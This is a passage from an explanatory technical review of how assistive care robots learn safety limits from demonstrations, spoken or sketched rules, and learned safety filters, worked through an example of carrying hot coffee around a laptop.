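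This calculation locates one point on the boundary and shows which side is forbidden, but not how far the forbidden region extends, so the laptop could be 10 cm wide or cover half the table. One demonstration may be enough if the developer knows the form of the rule and is missing only a number. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, with one recorded path each. For a quadcopter, they recovered the size of the obstacle exactly. For a swimming robot, they inferred a radius of 0.22 where the true value was 0.20. A running robot had to stay above position −3, and they inferred −2.98. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, they inferred −2.05, which is too strict. They link this error to demonstrations that were further from optimal.

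That error points to a weakness of the method when people give the demonstrations. The method treats any bend in the movement as a sign of a boundary, whether the carer is avoiding the laptop, hesitating or reaching around his own coffee.

### Finding the constraints that make the demonstrations likely

The other family allows for some imperfection. It assumes that people usually take good routes and sometimes take worse ones. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each route $\xi$ a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward $R(\xi)$. A set of constraints $C$ removes some routes and leaves the others to share the probability:

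$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \ \text{ for each permitted route}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\text{permitted } \xi'} e^{R(\xi')}$$

This model remains in use: *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets it out in the same form.

Suppose the cup has three possible routes. The shortest goes over the laptop and has a reward of −1. A middle route goes around the laptop and has a reward of −2. An outer route goes around the fruit bowl as well and has a reward of −3.

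| Route | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability with no rule | Probability if the laptop route is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | −1 | 0.368 | 0.665 | 0 |
| Middle | −2 | 0.135 | 0.245 | 0.731 |
| Outer | −3 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.269 |

Each probability is the route's exponential divided by the total for the permitted routes, which is 0.553 with no rule. The carer now takes the middle route. That choice has a probability of 0.731 if the laptop route is forbidden and 0.245 if it is not, so it favours the prohibition by about 3 to 1. The general formula is short. If a demonstrator with no rule would have taken a forbidden route with probability $p$, each demonstration that avoids it multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by

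$$\frac{1}{1-p} = \frac{1}{1-0.665} \approx 3$$

Three such demonstrations multiply the odds by about $3^3$, or 27. Scobee and Sastry assume that all constraints are equally likely beforehand, so the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 27 to 1. Someone who expected only one household in ten to have such a rule would start at 1 to 9 and reach only 3 to 1.

The odds also depend on how carefully we assume the demonstrator chooses. Scobee and Sastry represent this with a factor $\beta$ that multiplies every reward, set to 1 in the example. The same three servings give odds of about 8 to 1 for a more careless person with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 420 to 1 for a very consistent one with $\beta = 2$. A developer who overestimates the carer's consistency will therefore be far too sure of the inferred rule.

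There are too many routes across a real table to list, so Scobee and Sastry divide the space into cells and calculate how likely an unconstrained demonstrator is to pass through each one. A constraint can forbid a place, an action such as a sharp turn, or a feature such as being within 20 cm of a person. Their algorithm adds the constraint that an unconstrained demonstrator would be most likely to break, provided that none of the demonstrations break it, then repeats the step.

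Later methods replace the cells with neural networks. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood problem. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual training loop, in which the software trains a policy under its current guess at the constraints, updates the guess, and repeats until the policy behaves like the demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues object that this often takes a lot of trial and error, during which the robot may break the rule it is supposed to learn. With hot coffee, a developer would have to run that stage only in a simulator.

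### Six explanations for three servings

Explanations other than the laptop rule could also account for the carer's three servings by the middle route, and the same formula gives their odds.

| Explanation | Probability of one middle-route serving | Odds against "no rule" after three servings |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.245 | 1 to 1 |
| The outer route is forbidden | 0.269 | 1.3 to 1 |
| The carer dislikes the laptop route (reward −4 instead of −1) | 0.665 | 20 to 1 |
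| The laptop route is forbidden | 0.731 | 27 to 1 |
| The demonstrator cannot reach over the laptop | 0.731 | 27 to 1 |
| The laptop route and the outer route are both forbidden | 1 | 68 to 1 |

If nothing restrains the search, it always selects the explanation that forbids everything the carer did not do, as Scobee and Sastry point out. They suggest choosing from a library of plausible constraints or penalising large sets of constraints, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes such a penalty in its formulation of the problem. In their own experiments, Scobee and Sastry measured the gap between the demonstrated routes and the routes the model predicted (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and stopped adding prohibitions when another would narrow it by no more than 0.1.

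In the kitchen example, forbidding the laptop route narrows this gap by 1.09, and forbidding the outer route narrows it by a further 0.31. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot would adopt both prohibitions. The gap does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so the algorithm would accept the same two rules after only one. Scobee and Sastry saw this kind of error in a simulated grid of 81 cells, where a large share of the inferred constraints were false when there were fewer than ten demonstrations and the threshold was very low.

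They also tried the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into cells one foot square. The researchers derived the reward from recordings of people crossing the empty space. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the space and marked enough of its cells to make the rest unlikely to be visited, but it also marked three free cells. On a large table, a few unnecessary no-go areas would cause a carer little trouble, but on a small one they could block the only route to the woman.

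A single lapse causes the opposite mistake. If the carer carries the cup over the laptop even once, the formula gives that serving a probability of zero under the rule, and the algorithm discards the rule no matter how many times he followed it. If 4% of servings contained such a lapse, a set of twenty would more often than not include at least one. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future work relax the requirement that every demonstration obey the rule.

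The third row of the table shows the preference from the earlier route-planning example. A strong dislike explains the servings nearly as well as a prohibition does. The odds favour the prohibition by only 1.3 to 1, and a stronger dislike would bring them closer to even. Yet only the prohibition would still hold when the robot is short of time. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. It follows the field's standard approach, which assumes that the reward is known and looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. This makes the problem mathematically tractable, but it relies on an assumption to decide whether the carer was expressing a dislike or a prohibition, which only the carer can say.

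Some researchers therefore do not try to identify the constraints. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, estimate how closely each state resembles the demonstrated ones and train the policy to return to familiar states when it strays. They argue that methods that multiply the safety estimates of every step can be too cautious. A serving task of 120 steps, each with a 99% chance of being safe, has only a 30% chance of being safe overall. Such methods can also allow too much risk when a high reward leads the robot through states with only a 50% chance of being safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, keep the policy close to the demonstrator's while it pursues the reward, so it satisfies the constraints only softly.

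Neither method produces a rule that a therapist could inspect, which is a drawback in care settings. An inferred constraint, by contrast, can be shown on a screen as a shaded area of the table, and the woman can see at once if it stops short of her lap.

### Unattractive routes reveal nothing

Her lap is a difficult case for constraint inference even when every assumption holds. The carer never carries coffee over it, but he would rarely do so even without a rule against it, because the route is a long detour. If the route's reward is −10, a carer with no such rule would take it about once in 12,000 servings. By the same formula, a ban on the lap route would need about 40,000 servings to be as strongly supported as the ban on the laptop route is after three.

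Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid shows the effect on a small scale. One of its true constraints forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have chosen that move even if it had been allowed, and the algorithm did not infer the constraint from 100 demonstrations.

Constraint inference finds the prohibitions that made the demonstrator take a less efficient route. For example, if a demonstrator carrying coffee detours around a laptop, the robot has good evidence for a rule against crossing the laptop. But it learns no such rule about a person sitting nearby if the shortest route never crossed her lap. This becomes dangerous if someone moves the coffee machine and the shortest route now does.

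### Limitation or prohibition

The fourth and fifth rows of the table have the same odds because they predict the same behaviour. If the woman herself steers the arm and always goes around the laptop, she may be forbidding the short route, or she may be unable to push the arm that far. More recordings of this kind cannot show which explanation is correct.

Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviour that is "infeasible or prohibited" and treat the two alike. In their example of a car, a speed limit prohibits driving above 100 km/h, and the engine makes acceleration above 4 m/s² infeasible. The model can predict correctly what the driver will do without distinguishing between these limits. But a robot that takes over from the driver has a different engine, so it should keep the speed limit and ignore the old limit on acceleration. The walking experiment did not require this distinction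 because the researchers assumed that nothing restricted the volunteers' movement, but many of the people assistive robots serve do have restricted movement.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, make the opposite assumption, treating the demonstrator's limits as obstacles for the robot to overcome. A joystick that moves an arm along one axis at a time forces a person to demonstrate slow, jerky paths, and a robot that copies them will be slow and jerky too. Their method learns only how close each state is to the goal and does not use the demonstrated actions. A state $k$ steps before the end of a demonstration gets the score $\delta^k$, where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the robot earns a reward whenever this score rises. When the robot tries a path that leaves the familiar states and returns to them, the software fills in scores for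 the unfamiliar part, so the robot can earn rewards for taking a shortcut.

In a simple grid world, the demonstrator could not move diagonally and went along the top row and down the right-hand column. The robot learned to cut across the middle. On a real arm that picks up objects, a policy that copied the joystick demonstrations took 100 seconds, and the method reduced this to 12 seconds.

This is a clear improvement for someone who spent a minute and a half struggling with a joystick. However, Li and colleagues include hardware safety among the restrictions that hold demonstrators back, and in their simulations they limited the demonstrators' movements to imitate people who move a robot slowly for safety. Their main measure is the length of the robot's path, which would not show whether a shortcut, such as the obvious one over the laptop in the kitchen, crossed a place the demonstrator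 was deliberately avoiding.

When a user never does something in her demonstrations, an assistive robot cannot safely assume by default either that it is forbidden or that she is unable to do it. A robot that treats all her limitations as rules will refuse to fetch a cup from a high shelf she cannot reach, though she may need a robot for that very reason. If the robot instead mistakes her rules for limitations, it may carry hot coffee to places where she has deliberately avoided putting it.

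Better-chosen demonstrations could help show why the woman moves the arm around the laptop. Scobee and Sastry's comparison between an empty floor and an obstructed one suggests asking her to repeat the movement with the laptop removed. If she then takes the short route, she can reach it, and the laptop was the reason for the detour. If she still goes around, the reason may be her reach or her comfort. A carer with a longer reach could also demonstrate the task, although his rules may differ from hers. Asking her for the rule is simpler, provided she can put it into words.

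### Letting the robot choose the demonstrations

Avoiding an unattractive route provides no evidence that it is forbidden, but moving the start or the goal can make the route attractive. If the cup starts on one side of the woman's lap and has to finish on the other, the route over the lap is shorter, so a demonstrator who goes around it provides evidence that the route is forbidden. Someone has to think of that arrangement, which may be as hard as choosing good tests was for Sena and Howard's nursery workers.

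Qiu and colleagues' algorithm, published in December 2025, chooses which demonstration to request next. It represents the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a degree of uncertainty for every point in space. The algorithm uses the KKT conditions to find where the demonstrated paths touched a boundary, and fits the model to those points. It then draws several plausible versions of the boundary and finds the most uncertain point on each. It picks a start and a goal on either side of one of these points, so that an efficient path between them is likely to touch the boundary there. The new demonstration is added to the data, and the process repeats.

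The researchers compared this with choosing the starts and goals at random. They tested three obstacles with a simulated vehicle that steered like a unicycle, checking 2,500 points for each. Their method correctly classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of the points as safe or forbidden, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% for random choices. On the hardest obstacle, it misclassified 11 points, compared with 127 for random choices. With a simulated quadcopter, accuracy was 99.19% for their method and 94.23% for random choices. The advantage was much smaller for a rectangular obstacle in a simpler simulation (97.62% compared with 96.92%).

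These percentages combine two kinds of mistake. The robot takes a detour if a safe point is marked as forbidden, but it could burn the woman if a forbidden point is marked as safe. Most errors were close to the boundary, where an efficient robot will also carry the cup.

The study does not report any ordinary users among its participants. An optimisation program computed the demonstrations from the same cost function that the algorithm assumes, so they were as efficient as the method requires. Qiu and colleagues also ran the algorithm with a real seven-joint arm and found fewer errors than with random choices, but they give no accuracy figure for that test.

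A carer would find some of the requests odd, because the algorithm needs paths that run as close to the limit as possible, whereas a careful person leaves a margin. If he passes 20 cm from the laptop to be safe, the robot will place the boundary there and avoid a strip of table it could have used, though this error is at least on the cautious side. The choice of starting points is more worrying. The settings allow most starting points if the model gives them a 55% probability of being safe, and for one type 30% is enough. A bad starting point only wastes a calculation in a simulation, but in a kitchen the robot might ask the carer to begin with a cup above someone's hand. He could refuse, and the refusal would be useful evidence, but the published algorithm has no step for recording it.

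### Learning from better routes that nobody took

Safe demonstrations contain no examples of what is forbidden. Some methods add recordings of robots that may have broken the rules. Others use states that people have labelled as close to danger, which is one way to train a safety filter. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) generate the forbidden examples from the safe demonstrations.

The method first trains a model of how the robot moves, using only the demonstrations. It then takes 24-step stretches of the recordings and generates 64 random variations of the actions in each. The model predicts where each variation would lead and how much reward it would earn, including reward after the last step. If a variation would earn more than the demonstrator did, the method treats it as breaking a hidden constraint. A neural network learns to mark the states along that variation's path as forbidden,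 while the KKT conditions influence how it classifies the demonstrated states.

The assumption rests on a short proof. If the demonstrator always finds the best permitted path and the predictions are exact, any better path must break a constraint somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, and the researchers tested how often the conclusion was still right on five simulated robots. Between 92% and 100% of the selected paths contained a violation. Among the individual states on those paths, 75% to 100% were forbidden, so on the worst task about a quarter of the states that the software treated as examples of danger were safe.

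In four simulated mazes, the researchers compared the learned forbidden region with the true one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The average was 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE, an existing method that also learns from possibly unsafe recordings. When the researchers planned routes with each learned constraint, the share of time spent in forbidden areas fell from 17.4% to 4.2% in one maze and from 14.0% to 8.0% in the maze with the smallest improvement.

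The five simulated robots walked, ran or hopped under limits on speed, joint movement or position. The new method reduced the average number of violations by between 35% and 97% compared with ICSDICE. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, the average fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps. A two-legged robot with a similar limit still averaged 74 violations per 1,000 steps, so it was not obeying the constraint.

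The phrase "without unsafe data" in the paper's title refers only to learning the constraint. To test the constraint on the five robots, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on a benchmark that also contains 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour, and used the constraint to filter out the steps it marked as forbidden. The violation counts therefore come from policies that had access to more than safe demonstrations.

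No ordinary users took part in this study either. The demonstrations came from planning programs, automatic controllers and existing datasets, and the experiments ran entirely in simulation. Each of the five robots had about 50 demonstrations, totalling roughly 50,000 steps. Recording that many steps at ten per second would take a carer nearly an hour and a half of continuous movement.

A carer would also need a reward function. The researchers used an exact formula in the main experiments, but a carer has no formula for what makes a good serving. When the researchers replaced the formula with a network trained to predict the reward, violations rose on all five robots, for example from 15 to 89 on a four-legged robot with a limit on joint speed. A second network did better, with 67 violations on that robot, because it was also trained to match how the reward changes with each small movement.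 The researchers could calculate those changes because they had the true formula.

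## Limits stated in words, drawings and settings

A robot would need tens of thousands of demonstrated servings to infer that it must not carry coffee over the woman's lap, but she can state that rule in one sentence. She can also say whether she steers around the laptop by choice or because she cannot reach over it. But software has to translate her words into objects, distances and times before they can change how the arm moves, and the translation can alter their meaning.

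### What one sentence leaves open

Suppose the woman says, "Do not carry the cup over my laptop." Speech recognition turns the sound into text. The software then has to find the cup and the laptop in the camera image, turn "over" into something it can measure, and choose a minimum distance. She should then be able to check the result, and the robot has to store the rule so that it still applies the next day.

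Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, give a compact format for such rules in caregiving robots. Each constraint has five parts:

$$c = (s,\ o,\ r,\ m,\ \theta)$$

Here $s$ is the part of the robot that the rule restricts, including any tool it holds, and $o$ is the object or person concerned. The measured quantity $r$ is a distance, a region, an orientation or a velocity. The mode $m$ is the kind of rule applied to $r$, such as a minimum or a maximum, and $\theta$ is the rule's numerical value. The rule "stay at least 10 cm from people" becomes (robot, human, distance, keep-distance, 0.1).

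The woman's sentence specifies only some of these parts. If the carer's laptop is also on the table, "my" excludes it, but an object detector labels both "laptop". She mentioned the cup, so the empty gripper may presumably pass over the keyboard, and perhaps an empty cup may too. She did not say how far the cup must stay from the laptop. If she wants a 10 cm gap, the centre of the cup has to stay 16 cm from the laptop's measured edge, to allow for the cup's 4 cm radius and a camera error of up to 2 cm. With that margin on both sides, a laptop 25 cm deep would block a strip 57 cm wide, on a table that may be only 80 cm deep. She also did not say whether the rule applies only to this serving, for as long as the laptop is there, or permanently.

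The word "over" is the easiest part to get wrong. Here are four possible translations and what each would allow:

| Translation | Cup carried 30 cm above the laptop | Cup set down 5 cm beside the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup at least 10 cm from the laptop | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Keep the cup out of the column of space above the laptop | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Keep the cup out of that column and a 10 cm margin around it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
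| Move slowly within 50 cm of the laptop | Allowed | Allowed |

The first translation names the right objects and uses a sensible number, but it allows what she ruled out. If the robot checks with her by repeating her sentence, she learns that it recognised the words but not which row of the table it will follow. She could find that out from a shaded column on a screen or from a question about a borderline case, such as whether the cup may pass 30 cm above the laptop.

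Storing the rule raises the same problems. If the robot stores the coordinates of the column, the rule still covers the old spot after she moves the laptop. If it stores the label "laptop", the rule follows her laptop but also covers the carer's. Wu and colleagues use a language model to generate the preference-based constraints afresh for each skill, which takes about two seconds. This lets the rules adapt to the room, but a translation she has approved could change the next time the model generates it. It would be safer to store the approved constraint and ask her again only when something relevant has changed.

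### Attaching a rule to part of a skill

People could add rules to demonstrations before language models were available to translate them. In Concept Constrained Learning from Demonstration, the teacher dictates rules while guiding the arm by hand, such as "a cup must remain upright until over the bowl". The recorded positions alone would not convey this rule, just as twenty demonstrations of level serving do not show how much tilt is allowed.

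The method aligns several demonstrations in time and groups the recorded positions into keyframes, which are successive stages of the skill. For each keyframe, it fits a distribution to the positions, draws samples from it, discards those that break a rule, and refits the distribution to the rest. Keyframes where the set of rules changes always stay in the model, so the robot keeps the switch from "upright" to "free to pour". To perform the skill, the robot draws a permitted position from each keyframe in turn, and a motion planner connects them.

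Discarding samples improves on copying, which only makes a tilt beyond 15 degrees rare. But the sampling step checks only the chosen positions, so the path between two permitted positions on either side of the laptop may cross it unless the motion planner also applies the rule. The software also combines the rules from different demonstrations with a logical AND, so a rule that the carer forgets to dictate in one demonstration would presumably drop out.

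*ARC-LfD* (Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) lets users add rules after the robot has been taught. The user wears a headset that overlays virtual grippers on the room, along the path the arm would take. The user makes pinching gestures to pick a type of rule, adjust it and attach it to one keyframe or a range of them. Any virtual gripper that breaks a rule turns red before the real arm moves. The software then relearns the keyframes, and the user repeats the process until the path looks right.

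This is a good way for the user to check the translation, because the picture comes from the stored constraint and not from the user's words. Luebbers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which similar previews helped people spot collisions more quickly and accurately. Their own evidence is three case studies of adapting a skill, which show that the method can work but don't measure how often carers would use it correctly. Editing also requires pinching the air with a steady hand, so the carer or a visiting therapist would probably have to do it.

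The test version offered three types of rule. A height rule keeps the gripper above or below a plane, an orientation rule keeps it within a given angle, and an over-under rule keeps it inside a cylinder above a chosen spot. "Keep upright" is an orientation rule. "Not over my laptop" fits none of them well, because it requires the gripper to stay out of a cylinder. The researchers describe the three types as a subset of those the method could support, so a developer, but not a carer, could add the missing type.

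Rules are attached to keyframes, so they can begin and end within a skill. Wu and colleagues instead apply each constraint to a whole skill, and leave words such as "until" and "eventually" to future work. With their method, a carer who wants the cup upright on the way to the sink and upside down over it would have to teach carrying and emptying as separate skills.

### Drawing on a photograph

The woman can draw around the laptop to show which one she means. *AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lets people instruct household robots by sketching on a photograph of the room and, if they like, adding a few words. The software cuts each line into segments, starting a new one at turns sharper than 30 degrees or after about half a metre. For each segment, a neural network chooses one of seven actions: go forward, one of four turns, check the space under an obstacle, or cover an area.

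In one user study, 32 people specified two tasks on a tablet: mopping around a table, and wiping a section of a table while avoiding a cup.

| Group | People | Time to specify a task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 to 80 | 10 | 62.5 s | 90.0% |
| Told to communicate only by sketching | 8 | 55.1 s | 93.8% |
| Low technical literacy | 7 | 68.3 s | 85.7% |
| Control group | 7 | 49.8 s | 96.4% |

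These are good results for a short tutorial and about a minute of drawing, but the differences between the groups are small. The percentages fit 28 trials in each group of seven, or four per person, which would mean four failures in the weakest group and one in the control group. The researchers had asked people in the second group not to speak. These people did not have aphasia, and the stroke or injury that causes it may also affect how someone plans a drawing.

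"Avoiding the cup" was the only prohibition in the study. A trial counted as complete only if there was no safety violation, but Yang and colleagues do not separately report how often the robot touched or came close to the cup. Participants could also have kept the robot away from the cup by drawing their line somewhere else, which tells the robot where to go without forbidding anything.

Yang and colleagues' system has no action for avoiding something. Under its default text prompt, it also treats every closed shape as an area to cover, so if a user circles her laptop to protect it, the robot may try to wipe it. The team describes drawn keep-out volumes as a future extension.

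Adding the words "not the laptop" to a sketch may not help much. In simulation, the robot completed 60.9% of tasks with all inputs, 59.4% without the user's words and 32.1% without the sketch, so the network evidently relies mainly on the sketch. These figures are averages over all kinds of instruction, and words might matter more when they contain a prohibition.

Accuracy also falls as the drawing gets longer. The simulated robot completed 74.6% of tasks whose sketches had at most two corners and 46.7% of those with six or more. Of the failures on the long tasks, 58.1% occurred in the last third of the path, because small errors in position and recognition add up. If the woman sketches a winding route from the coffee machine to her seat, the last third, where most of these failures occurred, is the part closest to her.

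### Saying what feels wrong

People who cannot hold a stylus or make a pinching gesture may still be able to speak. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* showed ten adults with partial or complete paralysis (average age 45) videos of a mobile robot in a kitchen. The robot fetched objects and put them down near a person. A researcher controlled its arm remotely, while it drove and made announcements automatically. The participants gave their preferences in three ways.

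| Method | Average time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Complete |
| Free comments, spoken or typed | 6 min 16 s | Complete, 73 words on average |
| Comparing pairs of robot settings | 30 min (time limit) | About 41 of 153 comparisons |

Free comments were clearly less tiring than comparing pairs, but their advantage over the questionnaire is less certain. Commenting took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, and participants rated it lower on mental and physical demand but slightly higher on effort and frustration. The researchers attribute the higher ratings to one person who had just done the comparisons. The stronger argument for free comments is that people can use them to raise points that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire.

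A language model then translates the comments in two steps. It first sorts each comment into categories that occupational therapists use and writes a rule with a reason. If someone says that the robot scared her when it came up on her left, the rule might be that the robot should normally keep a medium distance, but a large one when it approaches her left side, because she feels unsafe there. The model then turns the rules into decision trees, one for each setting. In pilot tests, skipping the first step and translating the comments directly into decision trees caused severe logical errors.

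Two experts checked the finished trees and found all 42 rules in them. This is good evidence that the second translation was accurate, but the check could not detect a mistake in the first. To test the first, the researchers asked three occupational therapists to rate the reasoning and the resulting policies. They report that the therapists' ratings of the policies were within one point of each other in 90% of cases. This figure measures how closely the therapists agreed, not how safe they thought the policies were, although the researchers say the ratings were also favourable.

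Most participants said the settings chosen for them were appropriate and they understood how the robot would behave. No robot had yet run the policies, so they were approving a description of its behaviour. It is also unclear whether "a large distance" would be large enough for them, because the developers choose the levels for each setting and participants could only choose among them.

### What users can change and what developers fix

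People who need help with eating differ in what they need from a feeding robot, so they need to be able to change its settings themselves. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) talked to 21 people who need this help, then built a robot arm that feeds, offers drinks and wipes the user's mouth. One participant did not want the robot to try to feed her where her mouth had been if she turned her head. Another could barely move his neck, so he needed the food placed inside his mouth. He also wanted the robot to react only when he held his mouth open for a long time, because talking would set off an ordinary open-mouth signal.

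Users make such changes by typing or speaking. A language model turns the request into edits to a behaviour tree, a branching plan of the robot's steps and their settings. The developers allow the model only certain kinds of edit, and software checks the changed tree for safety before the robot uses it. Users can also ask what the robot will do, and a language model writes an explanation from the tree.

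A user can therefore decide how the robot moves through a meal, but cannot ask for a kind of movement that the developers left out. This limit is weaker for gestures, because users can create their own and the language model writes the code to detect them. If a new detector mistook a yawn for a request for food, checking the structure of the tree would not reveal the error.

*WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to estimate whether a person is ready for the next bite, and lets the user set how high the estimate must be before the robot moves forward. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot would wait more often than with 0.6 and offer fewer unwelcome spoonfuls. Two people with motor impairments tried it with the FEAST robot. Because the threshold applies to the estimate rather than to the robot's movements, the spoon would still move forward at either setting if the software wrongly estimated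 readiness at 0.95.

| System | Users can change | Developers fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jenamani and colleagues | Whether the arm retreats after a bite, the order of bites, the gestures and buttons that control it | The permitted kinds of edit and the safety check |
| *WAFFLE* | How readily the robot moves in | The sensors and the model that estimates readiness |
| *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* | Speed, notifications and distance in each phase of a task | The available levels and the hardware's motion limits |
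| Wu and colleagues | Preferences stated in words | Joint limits, 5 cm between parts of the robot, 10 cm from people |

The last row matters most for the laptop. Wu and colleagues call preferences "soft constraints" and reserve "hard constraints" for limits developers define in advance. Anything the user asks for is a soft constraint, so "do not carry the cup over my laptop" would be one too, however firmly she said it.

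A small calculation shows the consequences. At each moment, their software looks for a speed close to the planned one, and it adds a penalty equal to the square of any violation of a soft constraint. Suppose the cup is at the edge of the forbidden column and the plan is to move straight in at 10 cm/s. Reduced to this one direction, the software minimises

$$(u - 10)^2 + s^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad u \le s$$

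where $u$ is the speed across the edge and $s$ is the size of the violation. Stopping costs $10^2 + 0 = 100$. Moving in at 5 cm/s costs $5^2 + 5^2 = 50$, which is the minimum. So the arm slows to half its speed and carries the coffee over the laptop. If the constraint were hard, $s$ would have to be zero and the arm would stop.

There are good reasons not to treat every spoken request as a hard constraint, because a misheard one could leave a robot stuck with a spoon in front of someone's face. But a user who prohibits something should at least be able to find out if the robot is treating the prohibition as a preference.

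There is still little evidence that the FEAST approach is safe. Two care recipients, who were also co-authors, ate three meals each with the robot at home over five days. They needed few interventions from the researchers, reported a low mental workload, and said that they had more control than with a human caregiver. In one session, an occupational therapist who had not used the system before also personalised it. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes this session as validating the system's adaptability and safety. The therapist's success suggests that newcomers can change the settings, but one session provides little evidence about rare accidents.

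### Misheard, incomplete and conflicting rules

If speech recognition drops the last syllable of the woman's sentence, the rule becomes "do not carry the cup over my lap". The laptop is then unprotected, and the rule is sensible enough that neither a language model nor a carer reading the list later would have reason to question it. In the paralysis study, the software handled minor recognition errors from people with mildly slurred speech, but all the participants could speak or type. The researchers warn that errors could carry through the whole process for people with severe speech impairments, whose limits are also the hardest for a carer to guess.

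Even a rule that the robot hears correctly covers only what the speaker thought of. The woman's sentence does not mention the teapot, her phone or the grandchild's homework. Language models can help by proposing rules that nobody stated. In Wu and colleagues' system, the model adds a rule about the angle of a knife when someone is nearby. This also introduces errors. The researchers gave the model perfect descriptions of simulated homes and compared its constraints with those that three people had written.

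| Task | Generated constraints that were valid | Needed constraints that the model found |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 91.0% | 94.8% |
| Meal preparation | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| Grooming | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Bathing | 90.3% | 90.0% |

In grooming, about one in seven of the generated rules was wrong and about one in nine of the necessary rules was missing. Unnecessary rules can also do harm. An older method tested for comparison often produced so many constraints that no permitted movement remained, and the robot stopped at a barrier it didn't need.

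Reasonable rules can also conflict with each other. Suppose the laptop and the woman are 40 cm apart. The centre of the cup has to stay 16 cm from the laptop, and she has asked for 30 cm between the cup and herself, which adds up to 46 cm. If both rules are hard, the robot can't bring her the coffee. If both are soft and the penalty is the sum of the squared violations, coming 3 cm too close to each gives a penalty of $9 + 9 = 18$, while coming 6 cm too close to the laptop alone gives 36. The robot therefore comes 3 cm too close to both. She would surely rather risk the computer than her skin, but the formula that Wu and colleagues published gives every soft constraint the same weight. The carer might also state a rule that contradicts hers, and someone would then have to decide which rule the robot follows.

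Preferences can also clash when combined. In an example from the paralysis study, a person prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles her. The software builds separate trees for speed and notifications, so one tree has to contain a condition about the other setting. Otherwise, the robot will be both fast and silent.

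### Translations that look right

Mistakes in the form of a decision tree are fairly easy to catch automatically. In the paralysis study, the first language model produces ten versions of each set of trees. A second model scores them, checking that each question concerns a single observable fact and has distinct yes and no branches, and that every path ends in a valid setting. When the researchers planted such mistakes in 360 sets of trees, the second model scored them with 97% accuracy. If all ten versions contain mistakes, the process stops and a person has to look at them.

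The researchers instruct this second model to ignore clinical logic. Suppose a tree sets the speed to "high" whenever the robot is approaching the user. It would meet all three criteria even if the user had said that fast approaches scared her. The check can therefore confirm that a policy is well formed, but only someone who knows what she said can tell whether it reflects her wishes.

Wu and colleagues saw a similar failure with the older method in simulation. It could produce a sensible-looking constraint on a knife's orientation that didn't account for the person's position, so the robot could obey the constraint while pointing the blade at the person.

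Their own system includes people's positions in its description of the room, and it did much better in simulation. When it fed someone who was watching television, it satisfied all constraints 96.1% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the same robot without the constraints. When it bathed someone in bed, the rate was 65.9%, and even perfect perception raised this only to 73.5%. The software tracks people continuously but rebuilds its map of objects only once per skill. If someone slides the laptop across the table while the arm is carrying the cup, the rule may still apply to the place where the laptop used to be.

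In tests with real robots, five people aged 20 to 26 took part in each scenario and rated how safe they felt, how appropriate the robot's behaviour was and how satisfied they were. During social meals, they rated the robot with constraints higher than the one without. In the kitchen scenario with a knife, the researchers left out the robot without constraints because it would have been too dangerous, so there is no comparison for the high ratings there. The ratings are subjective, and a young adult who can step back from a blade may feel safe where someone in a wheelchair would not.

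## Blocking unsafe actions with a learned safety filter

A limit protects a user only if something enforces it while the robot arm is moving, such as a safety filter that replaces unsafe actions. People can teach a filter their limit without describing it in words or numbers. For example, a woman who can't say how many centimetres she wants between her hand and a hot cup can hold her hand near the cup and indicate when it feels too close.

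### How a barrier function limits speed

Many safety filters represent a limit with a control barrier function, $h$. It gives every state a number that is positive if the state is safe, negative if it is unsafe and zero on the boundary. Rejecting only the actions that make $h$ negative would come too late for a fast arm that needs time to stop. The filter therefore limits how quickly $h$ may fall:

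$$\frac{h(s') - h(s)}{\Delta t} + \alpha\, h(s) \ge 0$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the state after the proposed action, and $\Delta t$ is the time between them. The fraction is the rate at which $h$ changes. Far from the boundary, $\alpha h(s)$ is large, so $h$ may fall quickly. On the boundary, $\alpha h(s)$ is zero, so $h$ may not fall at all.

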